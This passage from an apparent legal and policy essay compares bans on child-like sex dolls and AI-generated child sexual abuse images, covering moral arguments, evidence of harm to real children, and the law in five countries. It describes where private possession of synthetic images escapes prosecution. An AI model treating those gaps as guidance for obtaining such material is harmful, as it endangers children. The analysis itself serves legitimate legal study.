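Chatterjee's argument is about society instead of the individual owner. She considers what she calls cultural harm, the idea that the circulation of abusive material makes abuse seem normal and acceptable. Other writers call this symbolic harm. The argument does not require proof that a particular owner will offend, but it assumes that public attitudes can change and that children are worse off when they do.

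Of the moral reasons for banning the dolls, cultural harm applies most easily to synthetic images, because a picture can reach thousands of people who never asked to see it, while a doll usually stays in one house. The argument is therefore stronger for shared images and gives little support to punishing someone for a single file that nobody else has seen.

### Objections to punishing without harm

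Many liberal writers hold that the state should punish people only for conduct that harms others or risks harming them, an idea usually traced to John Stuart Mill. On this view, a private vice may deserve criticism or treatment but not prison. Anyone who accepts this principle rejects Danaher's first premise, so evidence about the character of doll owners would not change their mind.

Defenders of a ban can reply that the harm principle allows the state to punish risk, as it does when it bans drink-driving. But researchers have measured how alcohol affects drivers, and there is no comparable finding for dolls. A government that accepts the harm principle therefore has to rely on a suspected risk, which officials wrote about in the 2019 memorandum as if it were established.

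Desbuleux and Fuss point out that countries banning child-like dolls have not banned adult ones, even though adult dolls presumably sell in larger numbers. If dolls taught men to abuse the people they resemble, adult dolls should worry legislators too. A legal moralist can explain the difference, because a child, unlike an adult, cannot consent to sex. Someone who supports the ban only because of the risk of escalation would need evidence that child-like dolls affect their owners differently.

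The moral arguments also face a separate objection from harm reduction. Danaher assumes the act harms nobody else. If dolls or synthetic images turned out to prevent some abuse, banning them for moral reasons would leave some children worse off, and his two premises give no way to weigh that harm. Salter's appeal to children's rights faces the same objection, because protection from abuse is the most important of those rights. Nobody has shown that dolls or synthetic images prevent abuse, so the objection is hypothetical for now, but it is a reason to keep studying the question after a ban.

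The moral wrong may also justify a lighter penalty than the risk to children would. Chatterjee describes a British offence, created in 2009, of possessing non-photographic sexual images of children. Parliament set its maximum sentence at three years, below the penalties for photographs, partly because no real child is involved. Australia's 15-year maximum applies to a doll, a synthetic image and a photograph of real abuse, so judges are left to distinguish between them in sentencing.

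Chatterjee accepts a version of the harm principle. If a doll is based on a real child, she would criminalise making, distributing and possessing it. If the doll is purely invented, she would criminalise distributing it, and making or possessing it with the intention of distributing it. She would exempt an invented doll made solely for private use, because she thinks banning it would intrude too far on privacy and freedom of expression.

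Australian law has no such exemption for dolls or images. The exemption would rarely matter for dolls, because few people could make a realistic one at home, but it would matter a great deal for AI images, which anyone with suitable software can make privately. A legislature that adopted Chatterjee's reasoning would have to exempt people who privately make wholly synthetic images, or show that such images create risks for real children even when the maker does not intend to share them.

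## Ways AI images harm real children that dolls do not

The escalation argument does little to show that privately made synthetic images endanger real children. But AI images can harm children regardless of what a viewer does next, in ways that dolls rarely or never do.

### Abuse images in training data

An image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the public web. These include ordinary photographs of children and, in some collections, images of child abuse. A survivor has a grievance even if the software never reproduces the picture, because someone has copied a record of the crime again and used it to build a product. The grievance is greater when an offender deliberately trains a model further on abuse images. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child abuse material online,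 regard this as directly re-victimising survivors, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

In December 2023 David Thiel, then at Stanford University, reported finding more than a thousand confirmed child abuse images through a public index of billions of web pictures. Developers had used the index to train popular image generators. Its maintainers withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but that did not change the models already trained on the original.

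Some large developers now scan their data before training. Amazon says that in 2025 it searched billions of items of public web content and removed 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos. It reported them all to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 and found that the other 99.6 per cent were false alarms. Amazon retracted those reports. Companies filed more than 12,000 other reports that year about abuse material in training data, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

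Abuse images do get into web data, and developers can remove many of them, but it is less clear how many get through. Amazon's scan looks for known images, as the company told US senator Chuck Grassley, so it can miss abuse that nobody has catalogued. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Thiel is still asking for more openness about how companies gather and analyse their training data.

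Training an image model on abuse material harms the children shown in it before any user asks for a picture. Two people could possess identical images, one from a model trained on abuse material and one from a model that was not, and probably neither would know which they had. Punishing possession therefore addresses this harm less directly than the proposed bans on collecting such training data. Possession matters more when an offender sells a model adapted with abuse images, or pictures made with it, because each customer gives the seller a reason to continue.

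### Pictures of a recognisable child

An altered image harms the child it shows, who may face ridicule at school, harassment or the fear that strangers have seen it, and proving that the picture is fake does not undo the humiliation.

The firmest evidence comes from NCMEC, which lists more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Most other statistics are totals of files or reports, not children. NCMEC's figure is a minimum, since many victims never learn that an image exists.

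In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed illegal material in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 ones. The "fake" category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children have been able to select it only since 2025, so part of the increase may come from more of them using it. The service received nearly 1,900 reports in 2025, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), so about one in five that year involved a suspected fake.

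In early 2026 the Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 said that they or a close friend had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, according to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026). The proportion who were victims themselves is presumably lower, and some respondents may have been referring to the same friend.

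Some of this harm happens in schools. In June 2025 eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, urged schools to report deepfakes to the authorities and said numbers had doubled. Federal police saw more students making deepfakes of classmates during 2024, sometimes to embarrass or harass them, according to ACS's *Police issue back to school tech safety warnings*.

Some dolls also portray a real child, like those that offenders in the Australian court cases altered using photographs. That child has much the same complaint as the subject of an altered image, although few people will see the doll unless its owner photographs it. A legislature concerned mainly with the use of a real child's likeness could write a single offence for dolls and images, but that offence would not cover most dolls or any wholly synthetic image.

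### Blackmail

In sexual blackmail, or sextortion, an offender threatens to share an intimate image unless the victim sends more images, pays money or submits to sexual activity. The offender used to need a real picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send one, and the offender made an explicit image of that child with AI and threatened to share it.

It is not clear how often AI-generated images are used in the sextortion of children. More than a third of the 1,175 Report Remove reports that analysts confirmed in 2025 involved some form of sextortion. By October 2026 such reports had passed the 2025 total, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. In Australia, eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, some of them from adults. None of these counts separates AI-generated images from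 genuine ones.

Boys account for 95 per cent of the British sextortion reports, but 97 per cent of the illegal AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025 showed girls. The images its analysts find online are therefore mostly not the ones that blackmailers use against boys. Blackmailers may send their fakes privately, where analysts never see them, or they may still rely mainly on genuine pictures.

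Blackmail is already a crime, but a ban on the images lets police lay a charge once someone has made the picture, before any threat. A wholly synthetic image shows no real person, so it gives a blackmailer no hold over anyone, but it could help an offender pose as another child. NCMEC warns that offenders can use AI to create fake accounts for approaching children.

### Time spent looking for children who do not exist

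Victim identification specialists look for clues in seized material that could lead police to a child in danger. AFP's *National Child Protection Week* describes an Australian team that searches millions of files and analyses material depicting hundreds of victims each year.

Realistic AI images can mislead these specialists into spending weeks searching for an invented child, or into dismissing a genuine photograph as synthetic and leaving a real child with an abuser. Shorten's *Child sexual exploitation crisis* reports a speech in which Reece Kershaw, then the AFP commissioner, said police faced the "diabolical scenario" of spending years investigating crimes against children who do not exist.

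The IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the real victim it depicts. They cannot do this when the child is invented. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the charity labels an image as AI-generated on grounds such as obvious mistakes in the picture or a statement from the victim. A convincing picture of an invented child could therefore be counted as real abuse. If so, official totals for AI-generated images are too low, and some searches for victims are already hopeless because the child does not exist.

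The Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, the AFP-led unit that includes the identification team, had a heavy workload even without this problem. It received nearly 83,000 reports of online abuse material in 2024–25, 41 per cent more than the year before, according to *Big tech companies are still failing to tackle child abuse material online* (2026). That figure includes material made with and without AI. Companies identify few of the AI-generated files they report. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent in the files had flagged just over 11,000.

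The evidence that detectives lose time trying to identify AI-generated children is mostly testimony from people who do this work. The lost hours are hard to count, because a detective who fails to find a child cannot be sure that the child isn't real.

The harm also gives legislatures a practical reason to ban realistic images even when they show no real child. If wholly synthetic images were lawful, anyone caught with realistic abuse material could say that software had made it, and prosecutors would have to prove that the child existed. In Australia they only have to prove that the person shown appears to be a minor. The IWF calls a related tactic the "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of contact abuse is AI-generated. In Australia, this claim might create doubt about the abuse charge, but the offender would in effect be admitting to possession of illegal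 material.

This reasoning also counts against Chatterjee's exemption for private use. Once police seize a device, they have to spend time examining the files on it, even if the maker never shared them and the law allowed them. The argument applies only to realistic images, because police would not search for a cartoon child. It does not apply to dolls, because an officer who opens a parcel can see that the doll is not a real child.

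### How many images there are

The volume of AI images multiplies their other harms, though it does not injure a child in itself. A manufacturer has to build each doll and get it past customs, whereas anyone can copy a file perfectly at almost no cost. AFP (2025) described a Danish investigation into a man who allegedly made AI-generated abuse material and sold it by subscription. Danish police allegedly identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries, and Australian police charged two men.

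Published growth rates vary widely, even for the same organisation in the same year. In 2025 the number of AI-generated images and videos that the IWF identified rose by 14 per cent to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of *reports* containing such material rose by 154 per cent, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of more than 26,000 per cent.

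*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. If the IWF counted 2024 and 2025 in the same way, this comparison is with a low year, because still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The six-month count for 2026 is still somewhat below the 2024 total. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* also points out that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so a count of images does not give the number of children depicted.

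NCMEC's figures have caused more confusion. Companies report to it on a form with a "Generative AI" box, which they tick for several different reasons. NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025, and the *New York Times* described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traced this misunderstanding to the box. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports after scanning its training data, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image.

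NCMEC later put the total number of reports for 2025 at 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon with no information police could act on. It now counts more than 400,000 and groups them by AI's role.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user applying AI to an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| A user trying to generate abuse material with an uploaded file and text | 30,000+ |
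| A company finding abuse material in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 200,000+ |

Only about 7,000 reports clearly involve what most readers would take the headline total to mean, which is generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material. In the largest category that NCMEC could describe, users applied AI to existing abuse files, most of which presumably show real victims. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covers a study by the research institute Childlight, which warned that the data are limited. The percentage in the title matches the rise in NCMEC's reports from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, so it apparently measures reports with any link to AI.

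AI-generated material still makes up a small share of reports. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026), so those with any link to AI made up about 2 per cent. In Australia, reports of AI-generated material rose 218 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to eSafety's *Generative AI and child safety*, but also from a low base. When users of X began making sexualised images with the platform's chatbot, Grok, eSafety said that reports to it had gone from "almost none to several" within a couple of weeks.

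### An invented child and a clean model

An AI image is most like a doll when it shows an invented child and comes from a model trained without abuse material. Such an image does not exploit a record of abuse or depict a real child who could be blackmailed with it. The model will still have learned what children look like from photographs of real children who did not agree to that use. That is a fair complaint, but it applies equally to harmless images made with the same model, such as a birthday card.

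eSafety calls it a "dangerous misconception" that AI-generated material is harmless because no real child was involved, and points out that the content can exist online forever. Permanence is a serious harm to a child who appears in a picture. If the picture shows nobody, permanence matters only because the image may go on misleading investigators, or help an offender persuade a child that sexual contact is normal.

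Few people could show that their image came from a clean model, a difficulty much like the one in Hammer's appeal. Parliament could presume that a real child was involved unless the defendant proved otherwise, as it did with the use of a carriage service. That would spare the few defendants who could prove that no real child was involved, but police would still have to investigate every realistic file.

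The case for banning altered images is much stronger than the case for banning dolls, because the victims are identifiable children and nobody has to predict what the owner will do. The case for banning realistic, wholly synthetic images is moderately stronger, because they make it harder to find children who are being abused and dolls do not. The evidence for this is testimony, not measurement. The case for banning an obviously drawn picture of an invented child, made with a clean model, is no stronger than the case for banning dolls. It rests only on moral arguments and the suspected effect on the viewer, and a picture is further from physical abuse than a doll is.

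## Why freedom of expression separates images from objects in other countries

Even a legislature convinced that realistic synthetic images should be banned needs the constitutional power to ban them. Many constitutions protect expression, and a picture is more obviously expression than a doll is. A government can defend a doll ban as product regulation, but it has to justify an image ban as a restriction on speech. In parts of the United States, a person can now be imprisoned for owning a child-like sex doll but can legally keep a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist.

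### American law on images of invented children

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and American courts apply it to pictures, films and books. It does not protect obscene material or sexual material made with real children. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if average people applying community standards would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual material made with real children even when it is not obscene, because making it abuses a child and every copy prolongs the harm.

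In 1996 the US Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated pictures. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 2004 the Australian Parliament used nearly the same words in the definition that now covers AI images.

The justices distinguished *Ferber* because that ruling depended on how the material was made. No child suffers in the making of an image that shows no real child, so the government needed another reason to ban it. *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an appeal opinion reproduced by LAW.co, reviews the four reasons the government offered in 2002. One was that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, but the Court answered that the government could not ban speech fit for adults because children might see it. Another was that the images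 encouraged paedophiles to offend, but the Court found only a "remote connection" between the images and any abuse.

The other two reasons concerned real abuse material. The government wanted to eliminate the market for it, but the Court thought that if synthetic images were a perfect substitute, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children. The government also said prosecutors would struggle to prove a picture showed a real child. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

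The Supreme Court's argument that synthetic images would replace images of real abuse looks weaker now. Software has made synthetic images almost free, yet NCMEC's reports show that many people still use existing abuse files. The Court's reasoning on proof matters more for any new ban. The best argument for banning realistic images is that real children are difficult to tell from invented ones, and the Court has already rejected that argument once.

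### Obscene images and the privacy of the home

Congress tried again in 2003. The new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers a visual depiction "of any kind" that is obscene and shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists. Because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, the statute avoids the main defect of the 1996 law.

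In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeal court, applied that reasoning to a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images. According to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, he argued that the law could not apply to him because the images depicted no real children. The judges replied that obscenity has no protection, whether the children depicted are real or fictional.

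*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) makes it harder for the government to punish possession at home. In that case, the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films in his house, holding that the government has "no business" dictating what people read or watch in their own homes. The Court limited this right in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which let states punish the private possession of images of real children. Ohio aimed to destroy the market that paid for the abuse, whereas Georgia had claimed an interest in protecting the viewer's own mind.

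Neither *Stanley* nor *Osborne* directly covers an obscene picture of an invented child. *Stanley* protects possession of obscene material at home, and *Osborne* removes that protection where there are real victims.

### The Anderegg case

That gap mattered in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated material to a minor's account. Prosecutors say the user was Anderegg and that he had made hundreds of realistic images on his laptop. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring obscene material to a minor.

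In Anderegg's case, the government concedes that the images behind the charges do not show a real child and cannot be linked to one. This makes the case a clearer test of wholly synthetic images than any of the Australian convictions.

The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and let the other three stand. On 25 August 2026, three Seventh Circuit judges unanimously agreed with him about possession, the only charge before them, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

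Government lawyers argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's possession involved interstate commerce, since his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The lawyers also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material depicting adults, but the judges read it as a ruling about the home, whatever the material showed.

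The government then argued that synthetic images endanger real children. According to LAW.co's copy of the opinion, the Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" with abuse, but the government gave much the same four reasons as in 2002. The judges reviewed research themselves and found it inconclusive. A US Sentencing Commission study reported that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. The study covered only convicted offenders, a weakness it shares with the Australian studies of doll owners. An earlier report by the commission found that most research did not show that viewing the material causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences.

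The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current software, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of them wrote separately to ask for its guidance. They noted that an image generator may have been trained on real abuse images, so demand for its output could increase demand for real ones. If prosecutors could show this, *Osborne* might apply again. The government had not made this argument, and the case record had too little evidence to test it.

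The ruling offers limited protection. Anyone who possesses an obscene synthetic image must have made or received it, and *Stanley* gives no right to receive obscene material. Prosecutors can still use the production charge against Anderegg, although the appeal judges did not decide whether making an image at home for private use is also protected. Their decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

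### Kentucky's ban on dolls

American states have found dolls easier to ban than images. Florida banned them in 2019 and Kentucky in 2024. Kentucky defines a child sex doll as an anatomically correct doll, mannequin or robot, or a body part, that has features resembling a minor's and is "intended for use in sexual acts". Those two requirements are close to Australia's resemblance and likely-use tests.

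Kentucky's legislature needed a new offence because its image law did not clearly cover dolls. Prosecutors had earlier charged a man who ordered two dolls with having an item that portrayed a sexual performance by a minor. A judge dismissed the charge because no actual child was involved, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *porn charge dropped against kentucky man who bought sex dolls*.

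The 2024 Act bans dolls that merely resemble a minor, but it defines a "computer-generated image" as one that appears to show an *identifiable person*, meaning someone recognisable by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The legislature had good reason to limit the definition this way, because the Supreme Court had expressly left altered images of real children out of its 2002 ruling, and several federal appeal courts have since denied such images protection. According to the Kentucky *Attorney General's Response to the Defendant's Constitutional Challenge*, one of those courts held that the harm altered images do to the children shown differs in degree, not in kind, from the harm done by images of real abuse.

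Under another section of the Act, prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor in a computer-generated image "actually exists", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that the person be identifiable. The Attorney General said that a court could delete the clause if it proved unconstitutional.

Kenneth Moore, from Union County, challenged the Act after police searched his apartment and charged him with trafficking in a doll and with offences over images. Five of the image counts concern pornographic videos altered to show the face of someone he knows. His lawyer described the doll as homemade and "essentially papier-mached", with the head of another doll attached (Ladd, 2026, *KY man challenges constitutionality of child sex doll ban. AG pushes back*, Kentucky Lantern).

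Moore's lawyer argued that the definition was too vague because it does not specify which features distinguish a minor from a small adult. He said that, read literally, it could even cover a Barbie. The Attorney General answered that ordinary people know what a child looks like and that a toy is not intended for sexual use. The second answer is stronger, because the Canberra import case suggests that even a jury with the doll in front of it can find resemblance hard to judge.

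*Court upholds Kentucky's ban on child sex dolls after constitutional challenge* (Ladd, 2026) reported that a county trial judge rejected Moore's challenge and upheld the law in October 2026. The decision does not bind courts in other states. But it came two months after the Anderegg ruling, so American courts had protected the private possession of a synthetic image and then upheld a doll ban.

### Is a doll a form of expression?

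Moore also argued that a doll is "an act of expression". If he is right, a ban on dolls needs the same justification as a ban on pictures, and *Stanley* might protect a doll kept in the owner's home.

The Kentucky Attorney General replied that a doll is a sexual device and that decorating a device does not make it speech, just as artwork on a drug pipe does not protect the pipe. He relied on *Sewell v. Georgia* (1978), in which the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by a shopkeeper convicted of selling a pornographic magazine and a sexual device. Such a dismissal counts as a ruling on the merits, but the Court gave no reasons, and the conviction may have rested on the magazine alone. *Sewell* is therefore weak support for the view that sexual devices are never expressive.

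The objection to his reply is that adult sex dolls are legal in Kentucky. A child-like doll works the same way and differs only in appearance. A law that permits one and bans the other therefore depends on what the object represents, which is usually a sign that a government is regulating expression.

This objection shows that a doll has some expressive content, as a sculpture does, but not that the ban is aimed at that content. Kentucky and Australia both allow people to make and exhibit a figure of a child in any material, however disturbing the idea behind it, unless it is meant for sexual use. The restriction therefore depends on the figure's physical purpose, and American courts often uphold laws that limit expression only as a side effect of regulating conduct. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card in protest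 because the government needed the cards for reasons unrelated to the protester's message.

The argument is weakest for an artist who exhibits a functioning doll to protest against the trade. Australia's possession offence has no exception for art, so the artist would have to persuade a jury that nobody was likely to use the doll for sex.

The same argument cannot justify banning images. A picture works by being looked at, so nobody can separate its function from what it shows. A government could argue that a sexual picture is also a device because people use it for arousal, but that is true of all pornography, including the films in *Stanley*. So the stronger Kentucky's argument is for dolls, the less its doll ban can support a ban on synthetic images.

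### Canada: one definition for dolls and images

Canadian courts, by contrast, reached their ban on child-like sex dolls through a law on images. Section 163.1 of the Criminal Code covers any "photographic, film, video or other visual representation" that depicts a person under 18 in explicit sexual activity, or whose dominant characteristic is the depiction, for a sexual purpose, of a child's sexual organs or anal region. Prosecutors apply that definition to dolls, treating them as three-dimensional visual representations.

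In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the possession offence and set constitutional limits on the definition. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression but allows reasonable limits on it. The court accepted a reasoned risk of harm to children without requiring proof that the material causes abuse, a much easier standard to meet than the direct connection American courts require. It also held that "person" includes imaginary people, and that "visual representation" is broad enough to cover computer graphics and sculpture.

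The Court made an exception for material that someone creates alone and keeps strictly for private use, because punishing it would come close to punishing thought. Whether an AI-generated image qualifies is debatable. The user could argue that the software is a tool, like a word processor. A prosecutor could answer that the user did not create the picture alone, since a company trained the model on other people's photographs. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if some of those photographs showed real abuse. The exception resembles Chatterjee's proposed exemption for private use.

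*Sharpe* made the Newfoundland prosecution of Kenneth Harrisson possible. Harrisson had ordered a doll that couriers delivered to his home in St. John's in 2013. In May 2019 the judge, Mark Pike, accepted expert testimony that the doll was child pornography, according to CFJC Today's *N.L. man found not guilty of possessing child pornography* (2019). Pike did not believe Harrisson's reasons for ordering the doll, but acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he knew what was in the box. The case still helps prosecutors argue that such dolls are child pornography.

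The Quebec Court of Appeal, a higher court, took the same view of dolls in *Yan c. R* (2024). A neighbour collecting Jun Jie Yan's mail while he was away saw a doll in his bedroom and called the police. The doll was about 123 centimetres tall, and a friend in China had sent it to him. Yan admitted that it looked under 18 but said he planned to use it as a mannequin for a blog on historical Chinese clothing.

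Justice Julie Dutil acknowledged that a clothed doll looks like a mannequin and does not, at first glance, fit a definition written for pictures. Yan's lawyer argued that the mere possibility of sexual use did not establish a sexual purpose. Dutil concluded that the court had to consider how the doll was designed to function, and upheld the conviction. In practice, the court added something like Australia's likely-use test to an image law, whereas the Australian Parliament wrote the test into a separate paragraph.

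Canada also gives doll owners a defence that Australian federal law does not. A person can avoid conviction if they possess the doll for a legitimate purpose related to art, science, medicine, education or the administration of justice, and their possession creates no undue risk to minors. The court in Dutil accepted that this could cover a planned work of art that merely used the doll. Yan lost because the trial judge had good reasons to disbelieve him. For example, he described adult women's clothing, but the doll and several accessories were plainly child-like.

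Canada, like Australia, intercepts child-like sex dolls at the border. In October 2024 customs officers in Ontario seized a doll sent from Japan, and police charged the addressee in Nova Scotia with child pornography offences, according to the RCMP's *Child sex doll seized at the border* (2024). In October 2025 Canada replaced the term "child pornography" in its Criminal Code with "child sexual abuse and exploitation material", for much the same reason that Australia had dropped the term six years earlier.

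### Germany: real, realistic and plainly fictional

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects expression but allows limits to protect young people. It protects art more strongly. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a pornographic novel about a prostitute's childhood could be art, and that officials had to weigh artistic freedom before restricting it.

Germany's doll offence, section 184l of its Criminal Code, took effect in July 2021. It covers a physical replica of a child, or of part of a child's body, that is by its nature intended for sexual acts. Making or selling one carries up to five years in prison, and buying or possessing one up to three. The government argued in its draft that using a doll might make someone want to do the same to a real child. The offence applies only to replicas of children under 14, so a doll that looks 15 is legal to own in Germany but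 illegal in Australia.

German law treats images differently depending on how realistic they are. Under section 184b, possessing pornographic content about a child under 14 is a crime if it shows an actual or realistic event, which includes a convincing AI image of an invented child. Since June 2024 the penalty has ranged from three months to five years in prison. Possessing a cartoon or other plainly fictional picture is not an offence under that provision, although distributing one is.

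German rules are looser for depictions of teenagers. Section 184c covers pornographic content about people aged 14 to 17, but its possession offence applies only to content that depicts an actual event. Someone who privately keeps a realistic AI image of an invented 16-year-old therefore commits no possession offence, though distributing the image is still a crime. Germany gives expression more protection when the depicted figure is older or less real, while Australia's definition makes neither distinction.

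### Britain: obscene imports and pseudo-photographs

British prosecutors have used the Customs Consolidation Act 1876 against dolls. It bans the import of indecent or obscene prints, paintings, photographs, books and "any other indecent or obscene articles". In 2017 a judge at Canterbury Crown Court ruled that a child-like doll was obscene, which allowed prosecutors to use the customs offence of evading an import ban, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Australian practice before 2019 was similar.

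An import ban does not cover a doll made at home, and as of 2025 possessing one was not in itself an offence in Britain. EU law also used to limit such bans. In 1986, in a case about adult dolls from Germany, the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain could not block goods on moral grounds if people could lawfully make and sell them in Britain. Britain has since left the European Union, so that ruling no longer limits its customs law.

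Image law in England and Wales is much broader. Since 1994 the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered the *pseudo-photograph*, an image made by computer or otherwise that appears to be a photograph. It counts as showing a child if the "predominant impression" is of a child, even if some physical characteristics are adult. Queensland's doll law uses the same phrase. Making an indecent pseudo-photograph carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one up to five. The law therefore covered wholly synthetic images that look like photographs before current image generators existed.

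The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created a separate offence of possessing a *prohibited image*, which covers drawings and cartoons. The image must be pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison.

Human rights law has not blocked these offences. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, protects expression but allows restrictions necessary to protect morals or the rights of others. In *R v Smethurst* (2001), the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that the law on indecent photographs breached that protection.

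### Realism as a legal threshold

In several countries, an image's realism can determine whether it is illegal or how severe the penalty is. In England, a picture that looks like a photograph carries a longer sentence than a drawing. In Germany, realism can determine whether private possession is a crime. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise "realistic images" of children, but allows them to exempt someone who makes such an image purely for private use. The exemption applies only if there is no risk of the image spreading and nobody used real abuse material to produce it. The second condition predates current AI image generators, but it could rule out the exemption for a picture from a model trained on abuse images.

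American law also has a realism threshold. Since 2003 the federal definition of child pornography has included computer images that are "indistinguishable" from a real minor, but not drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. Defendants can escape conviction by proving that no actual minor was used to make the image. Congress presumed that a real child was used and left the accused to disprove it, much as the Australian Parliament presumed that a carriage service was used. In a case like Anderegg's, where the government concedes that no child was involved, prosecutors have to use the obscenity statute instead.

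Realism is a sensible threshold if the aim of a ban is to protect police work, but a poor one if sexual pictures of children are wrong in themselves. It also creates borderline cases, such as a polished 3D animation that some viewers would take for a photograph.

The threshold has no real equivalent for dolls. Nobody mistakes a doll for a living child, and Australia's resemblance test requires only that a doll look like a minor, not that it look real. Moore's crude papier-mâché doll could therefore fall within a doll ban, while an equally crude drawing might be legal to possess in Germany.

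### One doll and one image in five countries

Suppose an adult keeps two things at home. One is a child-like sex doll bought overseas. The other is a realistic, sexually explicit AI image of an invented child, which the owner has shown to nobody. Both depict a child who appears to be about ten.

| Country | The doll | The synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Possession is a federal crime, up to 15 years | A federal crime, up to 15 years, if it is offensive and came over a carriage service; state law covers other cases |
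| United States | Depends on the state; a felony in Kentucky | Protected if not obscene; if obscene, *Anderegg* protects possession at home, but receiving or sharing it can be a crime |
| Canada | Possession is a crime under the image definition, up to 10 years | The same crime, unless the exception for private creations applies |
| Germany | Possession is a crime, up to 3 years | Possession is a crime, 3 months to 5 years |
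| England and Wales (2025) | Importing it is a crime, up to 7 years; possession alone is not | Possession is a crime, up to 5 years; making it carries up to 10 |

Four of the five systems punish possession of the image, and the United States is the exception. Laws on the doll vary more. England is stricter on the image than on the doll, while Kentucky is stricter on the doll. In neither place could a lawyer predict how the law treats one from how it treats the other.

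Small changes to the facts make the differences larger. If both figures looked 16, the German owner would commit neither possession offence, but the Australian would still commit both. If the image were an obvious cartoon, the German owner could again legally keep it, the English maximum sentence would fall to three years and the Australian maximum would stay at 15.

### Why Australia is different

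Australia's ban on synthetic images is unusually broad, and its Constitution does unusually little to restrain it. The Australian definition has no realism threshold, unlike the German and English rules, and no exception like the one for private creations in *Sharpe*.

The Australian Constitution has no general guarantee of free speech. Since 1992 the High Court has found in it an implied freedom of political communication, because voters cannot choose a government without discussing politics. The freedom limits legislatures' power but gives individuals no personal right to speak. Under the test from *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), which the Court later refined, a law that burdens political communication is valid if it pursues a legitimate purpose in a proportionate way.

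Most defendants could not rely on Australia's implied freedom of political communication, because a sexual image of an invented child rarely communicates anything about government or politics. A defendant who could, such as a satirist attacking a minister's record on child protection, would still be challenging a law with an obviously legitimate purpose. The offensiveness test would also help the government, because it already takes artistic merit into account.

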